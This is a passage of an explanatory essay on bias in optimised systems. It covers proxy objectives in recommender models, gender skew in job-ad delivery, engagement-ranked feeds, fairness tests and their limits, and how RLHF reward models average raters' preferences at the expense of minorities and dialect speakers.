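Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and their utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The designers put only A and B in the objective because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder. The example does not give minimum values, so we assume that each attribute can fall to zero.

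The best state for the designers is 5 of everything, which gives a utility of 20. If the system starts there and maximises A + B, this happens:

| C and D (each) | A and B (each) | Objective, A + B | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step raises the objective by only 0.14 and costs the designers 1.86, but the system takes it anyway.

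A short trial can be misleading because it may show only an early improvement. Suppose the platform used to show posts in chronological order, with little revenue or good engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, say (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards A and B, utility first rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1, which is lower than before optimisation began.

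The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, increasing any attribute too far must be either impossible or not worth the reduction it causes in the others, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low. If attributes in the example cannot fall below zero, the loss stops at 5.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute that the objective omits. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the omitted attributes. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, as she sees what the system has neglected.

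### From one person's wants to several groups' interests

In the model, all the attributes matter to the same person. They can also represent the interests of different groups, but this is a new application, and it changes what the numbers mean. Suppose each attribute is the quality of service that one of four customer groups receives, and the operator optimises only for the two groups that bring in the most money. Service for each of those two groups improves from 5 to 7.07, while service for each of the other two falls from 5 to 0. The total falls from 20 to 14.1, but nobody experiences that total. The favoured groups are better off, and the operator has no reason to revise its objective unless the neglected groups have some power over it.

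The application also assumes that the groups compete for the same resources, as pupils do for forty tutoring places. That assumption fails when a bank rewrites its loan letters in plainer English for customers who struggle with the language, because everyone else benefits too.

The model also assumes that the neglected groups have no weight in the objective, but most operators have some reason to care about them, if only because unhappy customers leave. If the two neglected groups have a tenth of the weight of the others, each gets 0.7 and the total is 15.5. At half weight, each gets 3.2 and the total is 19.0. A very small weight therefore helps these groups little, but they can do tolerably well with less than equal weight.

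Laws and professional rules can also set minimum standards. A minimum of 3 for every group would stop the process at the second row of the table, where the total is 18.8. And many operators never get near the optimum, because their systems are not good enough.

The assumption that the groups' interests can be added up is the hardest to defend. When one person's interests are added up, the total is how well off she thinks she is. Adding across groups assumes that an extra point of service is worth the same to each group, which is a value judgement. A group with few alternatives may need the service much more than other groups do. Developers face the same judgement when they train a single chatbot on many people's preferences.

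The model therefore gives good reason to expect neglected groups to lose out when resources are scarce, but predicting how much they will lose requires evidence from real systems.

### Job adverts that reach more men

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same Facebook advert, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over. The website offered up to 20 cents per click, and later up to 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advert.

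Facebook showed the advert about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28 per cent. Among people aged 35 to 44 the difference was 45 per cent.

Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so the gap did not arise because the algorithm had learned that women were less interested. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or were less likely to work, although this is a weaker test because the researchers had to treat countries with missing data as if they scored low.

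Lambrecht and Tucker think the most likely cause is price. Facebook sells advertising space in automatic auctions that take into account each advertiser's bid and how likely the user is to click. Facebook's recommended bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and 10 to 13 cents higher for women aged 25 to 44. In data from an online shop, women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket, so shops may be willing to pay more to reach them.

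The website paid about 12.1 cents per click for both sexes, which is consistent with this explanation because it had offered the same maximum for everyone. It would have lost the more expensive auctions and paid similar prices in those it won. The researchers could not see other advertisers' bids or how Facebook's algorithm worked, and they call their evidence on price suggestive, not conclusive.

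They then tried similar adverts on three other platforms in the United States:

| Platform | Times shown to women | Times shown to men | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 191 countries | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | 0.167% | 0.131% |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | not reported | not reported |

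Men saw the advert more often everywhere, but these tests were small and the causes may differ. On Instagram, men were also more likely to click, and Google required the researchers to target keywords such as "engineering careers", which could have affected who saw the advert.

Women received less information about well-paid careers, which is evidence of an unequal effect on groups, although nobody measured whether fewer of them applied for jobs as a result. The sales system probably met the platforms' aim of selling space to the advertisers who valued it most, but it did not meet the aim of the website, which had asked for its adverts to be shown to both sexes. Women still received 44 per cent of the Facebook adverts, far above the minimum that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict, probably because many women cost no more to reach than men.

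The researchers tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget, but Facebook rejected the adverts. To comply with American anti-discrimination law, it did not let job adverts exclude either sex. A rule meant to stop employers from hiding jobs from women therefore also prevented this website from reaching more women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could instead offer to balance an advert's audience automatically.

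*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) extended this research by testing whether men and women see different job adverts only because their qualifications differ, a question that matters in court. After accounting for qualifications and other factors identified in earlier studies, the researchers found that Facebook still delivered some job adverts unequally by gender, but they found no such skew on LinkedIn. They attribute the skew to the platform's own choices about what to optimise, so competition from other advertisers may not be the whole explanation. The LinkedIn result suggests that a platform can sell job adverts without a large skew.

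### Feeds that maximise engagement

Social media companies choose which posts to show largely by predicting what users will do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those that people report "stated". The two can differ, since people often stop to look at things they would rather not have seen.

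In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, without having seen the feed first.

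The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets in the chronological feed typically varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets, by 0.17.

Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So Twitter was getting the engagement it wanted, and the algorithm conflicted with users' stated wishes mainly on political tweets.

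The audit is good evidence of a specification gap, but not of bias against one group, because the algorithm's main political effects appeared among both left- and right-leaning users. It also covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

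Ranking by what users say they want would only partly help. When the researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A system that serves its users' stated wishes can therefore still ignore the people targeted by that hostility, who are also affected. This problem was much smaller in a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it could not show what a real platform might achieve.

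Other studies do find unequal effects. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. They think this is because people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends more carefully, so scrolling data contain more unconscious prejudice. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the racial gap in News Feed remained after the researchers accounted for which posts users said they wanted to see. The friends lose out too, because their posts reach fewer people.

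The gap can also vary with users' politics. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in late 2024, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, while the correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a replication also found a worse match for Democrats.

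One plausible explanation is that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". Democrats in the study tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps to argue, and the algorithm may have responded by showing them more. But only 149 participants provided usable engagement data, and Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the cause directly. An unequal mismatch also does not necessarily mean unequal harm. Someone who values tradition may benefit from reading people who don't, and the study did not measure whether Democrats were worse off.

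### Whether the operator's goal can define bias

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most technical definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's goal, usually profit, for granted, because they describe bias as a departure from that goal. Under such a definition, a platform could call its advertising system unbiased because it treats every user according to what advertisers will pay.

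He imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will contribute most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that she will have children and he will care for elderly relatives, which could make them less available outside normal hours. An economist examines the algorithm and finds no discrimination, since it maximises profits as intended.

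The mathematics behind this verdict is fairly simple. Let M be a worker's contribution to profits, D = 1 if the firm hires the worker, and A the worker's group. A common test for discrimination in hiring asks whether

E(M | D = 1, A = 1) = E(M | D = 1, A = 0)

Under this test, the workers hired from each group should be equally productive on average. If the women a firm hires are more productive than the men, the firm may be holding women to a higher standard, and it could make more money by hiring more women and fewer men. The test therefore uses lost profit to detect unfairness to women.

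Kasy proves that as a firm approaches the highest possible profit, several standard measures of unfairness shrink towards zero. Suppose a productive worker is worth 1 to the firm, an unproductive one is worth 0, and the wage is 0.5. Applicants are split evenly between two groups, and half of each group is productive. Let R be the average profit per applicant that the firm loses compared with what it would earn if it knew everyone's productivity. The share of productive applicants it hires can differ between the groups by at most 16R. If R is 0.001, the difference is at most 1.6 percentage points.

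But real employers are far from perfect knowledge. A firm that misjudges one applicant in five has an R of 0.1, which raises the limit to 160 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. Kasy gives an example of a firm that uses its information as profitably as possible, yet everyone it hires from one group is productive, compared with only three quarters of those it hires from the other. When predictions are imperfect, meeting a fairness test can require something that maximising profit does not. For instance, a rule that employers must recognise talent equally well in every group could force them to spend more on assessing people they currently judge badly. This is the best reply to Kasy, and it shows that he overstates how closely fairness and profit coincide.

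Every fairness test that compares people of equal merit accepts the company's definition of merit. If that definition includes working late, parents and carers will score lower, and better prediction will not change that. Kasy acknowledges an exception for tests that require equal rates of hiring or promotion across groups, regardless of merit.

He would prefer to ask how a decision changes people's lives. If Y is a person's welfare, one can judge a system by the average of v(Y), where v gives more weight to gains for people who have less. Suppose v is the logarithm of income. Promoting someone from £30,000 to £40,000 adds 0.29, while promoting someone from £60,000 to £70,000 adds 0.15. By this measure, the first promotion does about twice as much good, even if the second earns the company more.

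This approach requires somebody to measure welfare and choose v, which is at least as contentious as choosing a fairness test. It also doesn't capture everything people object to in discrimination. If an employer rejects a woman because of her race, she has a complaint even if the job goes to someone equally poor. Kasy acknowledges that a measure of social welfare could take race into account and give some weight to profits, and he still thinks discrimination is worth studying as one cause of inequality.

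An outcome can be biased in the moral sense even if it meets the operator's objective. Higher prices may explain why fewer women saw the STEM advert, but whether that was biased depends on what women lost and whether the benefits of selling advertising space this way make up for it. Kasy is right about this, though fairness tests can do more than he suggests.

### Changing the predictor or the decision rule

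Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, also start from social welfare, but they ask which part of a system to change. They imagine a public-spirited decision-maker with a limited number of places to fill who wants to help a disadvantaged group. She could change the predictor, for example by hiding applicants' race from it, or keep the predictor and change the rule that turns its predictions into decisions.

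The welfare measure multiplies each selected person's outcome, such as how productive they are at work, by a weight for their group, then adds up the results. If θ is an applicant's predicted outcome and ψ is the weight, the best policy is to rank everyone by ψ × θ and fill the places from the top. Suppose the weight is 1 for the advantaged group and 1.25 for the disadvantaged group, and the places run out at a weighted score of 0.5. Advantaged applicants then need a predicted outcome of 0.5, and disadvantaged applicants need 0.4.

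The weights affect the cut-offs but not the predictions. A less accurate predictor would only make it harder to find the strongest candidates within each group, including the disadvantaged one. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker should give the predictor all the useful data available, including group membership, and pursue equality through the decision rule.

More surprisingly, they find this holds even if the labels are biased. If managers' reviews underrate women, the decision-maker can predict the reviews as accurately as possible and then correct the predictions for the bias she believes the managers have. The labels are worth using as long as she thinks they contain some information about real performance.

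This result is compatible with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof that extra inputs can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy, because the two assume different things about the person who uses the score. The judge in their example takes the score at face value. A judge who knew exactly how policing affects arrests could use the neighbourhood data and correct for the error. Few people know that much about their labels, so the advice to include every available input is risky for most organisations.

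Separate cut-offs for different groups can also be illegal. If an organisation must treat people with the same score alike, it may be able to pursue equality only by changing how it calculates the score. The law can rule out the simplest correction, as when Facebook refused to run separate campaigns for men and women. The argument also assumes that the available data are fixed, so it is not an objection to collecting a better label, as the health-cost researchers did.

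The second half of the paper deals with private companies, some of which want to discriminate. Without algorithms, a regulator that lets companies consider many characteristics helps unprejudiced ones choose better workers, but also lets prejudiced ones use irrelevant characteristics to keep a group out. Algorithms can remove this dilemma if companies must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict performance and require prejudiced companies to decide as the others do, which reduces discrimination to zero in the paper's model.

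That conclusion assumes that the regulator is content with the way unprejudiced companies rank people, which Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It leaves out cases like the STEM advert, in which women may have lost out even though no advertiser wanted to exclude them. Disclosure might not have revealed the problem either. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that anyone reading the code would probably have found only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

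The distinction between predictor and decision rule is still useful in such cases. An advertising platform could keep its predictions of who will click and change how it allocates adverts, by balancing the audience for job adverts as Lambrecht and Tucker propose. For a social media company, predictions of replies and clicks contain too little information about what users want on reflection, so it also needs to ask users and predict their answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already do this to some extent and that it can help retain users. Engagement still has the most influence on what people see, partly because companies have far more data on clicks than on survey answers and partly because they earn their money from advertising.

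## Language models trained on averaged human preferences

Companies that build chatbots usually ask people which answers they prefer. They then tend to merge these judgements into one score and train a single model to raise it. The chatbot can therefore please most people and still serve some groups worse.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. They usually then train it on examples of good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with people called raters, who compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.

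From these choices the developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a number called a reward. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. For answers a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b), it is:

P(rater prefers a) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is e raised to the power of *a*'s reward, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each answer's reward. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If *a*'s reward is 1.39 higher, *a* has an 80 per cent chance. Training sets the rewards to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so if 80 per cent of raters prefer *a*, its reward ends up about 1.39 higher than *b*'s.

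The developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β controls how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gave a and b equally often. If β is 1, the new model gives a 80 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. If β is 5, it gives a 99.9 per cent of the time, and the fifth of raters who preferred b almost never get it. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also assumes that one set of preferences fits everyone.

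A language model trained on averaged human preferences is optimised for the approval that raters would probably give, which is a proxy for what users need. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that non-expert raters tend to judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length. A rater who cannot check legal answers may well choose the one that sounds right.

### How a strong minority preference loses

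Raters disagree, and the reward model normally has no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It proves that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which in effect scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against each other answer, averaged over those answers.

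Their example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. To put invented numbers on this, suppose 80 per cent of raters are well off and 20 per cent are poor, and each group finds three possible answers this useful on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Well-off students | Poor students | Average usefulness | Borda count |
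|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The grant answer is the most useful on average, but the reward model ranks it last because each choice counts equally, however much the rater cares. If the information were worth 1,000 to poor students instead of 10, they would make the same choices and the ranking would not change.

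Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose well-off students are only 60 per cent of raters and rank essay advice first, the grant second and campus visits last. Poor students rank the grant first, campus visits second and essay advice last. Essay advice has a Borda count of 0.6 and the grant 0.7, so the grant wins, even though most raters prefer essay advice. The result depends partly on which other answers raters compared. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, so real datasets may produce other rankings.

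Preference learning ranks answers by average usefulness if raters' differences are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when a group has unusual needs on particular subjects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, so developers would need other information, such as how much an answer matters to each rater. Using that information is risky because people with extreme views would gain influence.

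Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a model's average usefulness can fall below the best achievable level. In the worst case, the factor by which it falls short is about twice as large under RLHF and DPO as under an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. When training also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, the factor under RLHF and DPO can be exponentially larger or have no limit. These worst-case figures do not measure how much real users lose.

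### Who rates, and what they can choose

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts related to gender. They estimated that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

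The researchers then trained seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These differences are roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so the choice of raters had a consistent but modest effect. They do not show that any group's ratings produce a better chatbot. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and its scoring of emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

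The method of merging ratings made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Keeping every rating provides more training data, but that cannot fully explain the differences, because averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer. Averaging probably works better than majority voting because an average still reflects one rater's strong objection.

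Comparisons can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79 per cent of the prompts in its data, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A reward that picks only one answer treats the other acceptable answers as failures.

The instructions developers give raters also affect how a reward model scores answers. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on the harmlessness half. The model trained on both did so 25 per cent of the time, a compromise that nobody had asked raters to make.

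Even a perfectly representative group of raters can choose only from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 leading models of the time almost always favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, which matched only 41 per cent of the human preference scores.

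When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. A grieving person who would like the chatbot to mention their faith cannot express that preference if no answer does so. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 60 per cent simply by asking the model for four answers that represent diverse values. This also made several training methods better at learning traditional preferences. They used the technique to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they have made public.

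### Group differences in reward models

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment concerns dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 sets of prompts and answers, first in mainstream American English and then in a machine translation into African American Language (AAL). All 17 were worse at identifying the preferred answer in AAL, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher in AAL.

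With AAL prompts, every model also rewarded answers in mainstream English more than answers in AAL, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This difference is easier to excuse than lower accuracy and may not be a harm, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Translation errors could explain some of these results. On pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine models scored AAL higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts had no prompts, unlike the texts reward models usually score. The study's evidence that reward models are less reliable on AAL is therefore stronger than its evidence that they penalise it.

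Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the rewards that seven models gave to answers to 493 American survey questions with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was very consistent for income groups (0.91) but much less so for ethnic groups (0.3). Prompts that asked for a particular group's view did not remove the differences.

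A model that rewards all the options equally will match groups whose members disagree with one another, so the ranking of groups may partly reflect how much each group's members agree. Matching survey opinions is also a poor test of whether a chatbot helps someone with a tax form.

Better reward models may be less biased. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, but the differences were noticeably smaller in the two best performers.

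### Bias from before the comparisons

A reward model can be biased even if its raters were not. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested whether adding short phrases that identified a person's race or gender changed the models' preferences. It found bias in every type of model trained, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data. But a reward model usually starts as an existing language model and can inherit its biases.

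Christian and colleagues studied how ten reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about freedom and success, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Llama and Gemma already showed this pattern after pre-training.

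When the researchers trained new reward models from both on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen. This is a difference in values, not worse treatment of a group, but it shows that a reward model can contain preferences that no rater expressed.

Stereotypes also appear early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often more than 780 saved versions of language models, taken from different points in training, assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this tendency rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, and later stages changed it little overall. Post-training, which includes preference training, strengthened stereotypes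 about professions by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 but weakened them by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2. Racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three model families tested.

The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest chatbots. The test also measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not what it writes to users. Preference training could lead a chatbot to give more careful replies without removing the underlying association.

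*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a reason why preference training often changes so little. In two widely used datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, so they contained little information about values. Training can create a new tendency when the comparisons contrast kinds of behaviour. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a bias towards harmless options mainly during DPO. A related model, trained on comparisons that ranked the quality of reasoning, did not acquire this bias. Comparisons biased against a group of people could presumably create a bias against that group in the same way. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, found that ordinary reward models largely copied a gender bias in people's choices.

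Developers can test a model before and after preference training to see whether that training introduced a bias or the model already had it. If the model already had it, recruiting a wider range of raters will help only if their comparisons address the bias directly.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. A wide range indicates that something unrecorded, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer. The developer can then train the chatbot cautiously by using the low end of each range. On the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, this reduced the share of harmful answers preferred from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

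Caution works well when raters disagree about danger, but it could hurt a minority with unusual needs. In the first version of the college example, raters disagree most about the grant answer, so it would get the widest range and a cautious developer would rank it even lower.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A shared reward model predicted their choices with 46.9 per cent accuracy, worse than guessing. Separate models raised this to 67.9 per cent and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to a dominant majority, but each group had 20 raters, so the cause was probably something else.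 The groups also differed in style, and such differences are easier to separate than differences in values.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that the same amount of data and training improved the match with some real groups' opinions more than others. The training also changed the models' sycophancy, or how readily they told users what they wanted to hear. Some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell, so the average hid the changes. The training data kept only the most popular answer within each group, so the views of people who disagreed with their own group were still left out.

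Developers must also decide how far a group's model may differ from a global one. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for individual countries but gives less weight to preferences that differ sharply from a global model's, to avoid making them "overly biased". Those may be the preferences that people in each country most wanted the model to learn.

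*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a set of reward models that divides over answers in the same proportions as the raters do, without assigning raters to groups in advance. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, about 70 per cent of the models should score it higher. The paper still recommends a neutral answer or a refusal for some highly contested questions.

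Written principles make the trade-offs easier to see. People can read the principles and object to them, which they cannot easily do with a reward model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public contributed the principles used to train a language model. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the developer's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. But as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, choosing the principles that most participants support is still a kind of majority rule.

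OpenAI tried a similar consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The company adopted some of the changes that participants' rankings suggested and rejected or postponed others. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later research. Such a process can bring a company closer to the public, but it does little for people with minority views.

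### Disagreements that developers should not average

Kazeev and Phan object to treating people's preferences as the target at all. A chatbot should not learn to repeat a falsehood because most raters believe it, or to flatter them because they enjoy it. They argue that developers should train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, models could adapt to different languages, customs and reasonable views about values.

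This is persuasive for factual accuracy. Nobody should get worse medical information because their neighbours believe a myth, and reward models should judge a request equally well in any dialect. Lawfulness is harder, because some laws are unjust and some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan discuss both problems and say that developers should either obey or leave the market when a law compels false statements. Someone still has to set the limits, so LaCroix's question of whose goals count remains. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers at least state whose judgements define success.

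The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no system can match everyone's preferences equally. It also reports that some researchers worry that technical work on pluralism distracts from the concentration of wealth and power. A company can consult thousands of people about a chatbot's tone without giving them any say over how the company makes money.

Fixed limits would not settle the college example either, because essay advice and grant information are both accurate, honest and lawful. But the students disagree mainly because their circumstances differ, so the chatbot could ask each student whether they are worried about the cost and answer accordingly. Averaging is hardest to avoid when everyone must get the same answer, as with a default reply to a question about abortion.

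## What statistical bias tests detect and what they miss

Organisations usually look for bias by comparing a system's scores, decisions or errors across groups. There are many such tests, and they can give opposite results for the same system. A small invented example shows why.

Groups A and B each contain 100 people, 40 of whom have a high need for care. All 40 in group A have high recorded costs, but only 20 of the 40 in group B do, because the other 20 have trouble getting to a doctor. A hospital wants to find the people with high need but uses a model that predicts costs, as the hospital in the 2019 health study did. The model predicts costs perfectly, so it selects 40 people from group A and 20 from group B.

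### The main tests

Let G be a person's group, S their score, and D = 1 if the system selects them. Let Y = 1 if they have the outcome that the tester uses as the standard, such as high costs or high need. Most bias tests check whether one of these quantities is the same in both groups:

- the selection rate, P(D = 1 | G)
- the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), and the false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G)
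- the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), which is the share of selected people who have the outcome
- the average outcome at each score, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G), which must match at every score s for calibration across groups

Another kind of test changes only a group cue, such as the name on an application. If x is the rest of a person's record, the test measures the average of S(x, cue A) − S(x, cue B), which should be zero. The admissions experiment used a test like this.

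Here are the hospital's results, assuming that its model uses past bills and diagnoses but no group cues:

| Quantity | Tested against cost: A, B | Tested against need: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40%, 20% | 40%, 20% |
| False positive rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| False negative rate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% |
| Share of selected people with the outcome | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Share of unselected people with the outcome | 0%, 0% | 0%, 25% |
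| Change in score when only the group cue changes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the hospital tests for bias using cost as the outcome, only the selection rates differ between the groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a common threshold for such gaps, the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is half of group A's, so it falls below the threshold.

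Testing against need reveals two more problems. The model misses half of the people in group B who need care, and a low score means different things in the two groups, since a quarter of the unselected people in group B are in high need, compared with none of those in group A. The positive predictive value doesn't reveal these problems because everyone the model selects needs care. Changing the group cue doesn't reveal them either, because the model never used it.

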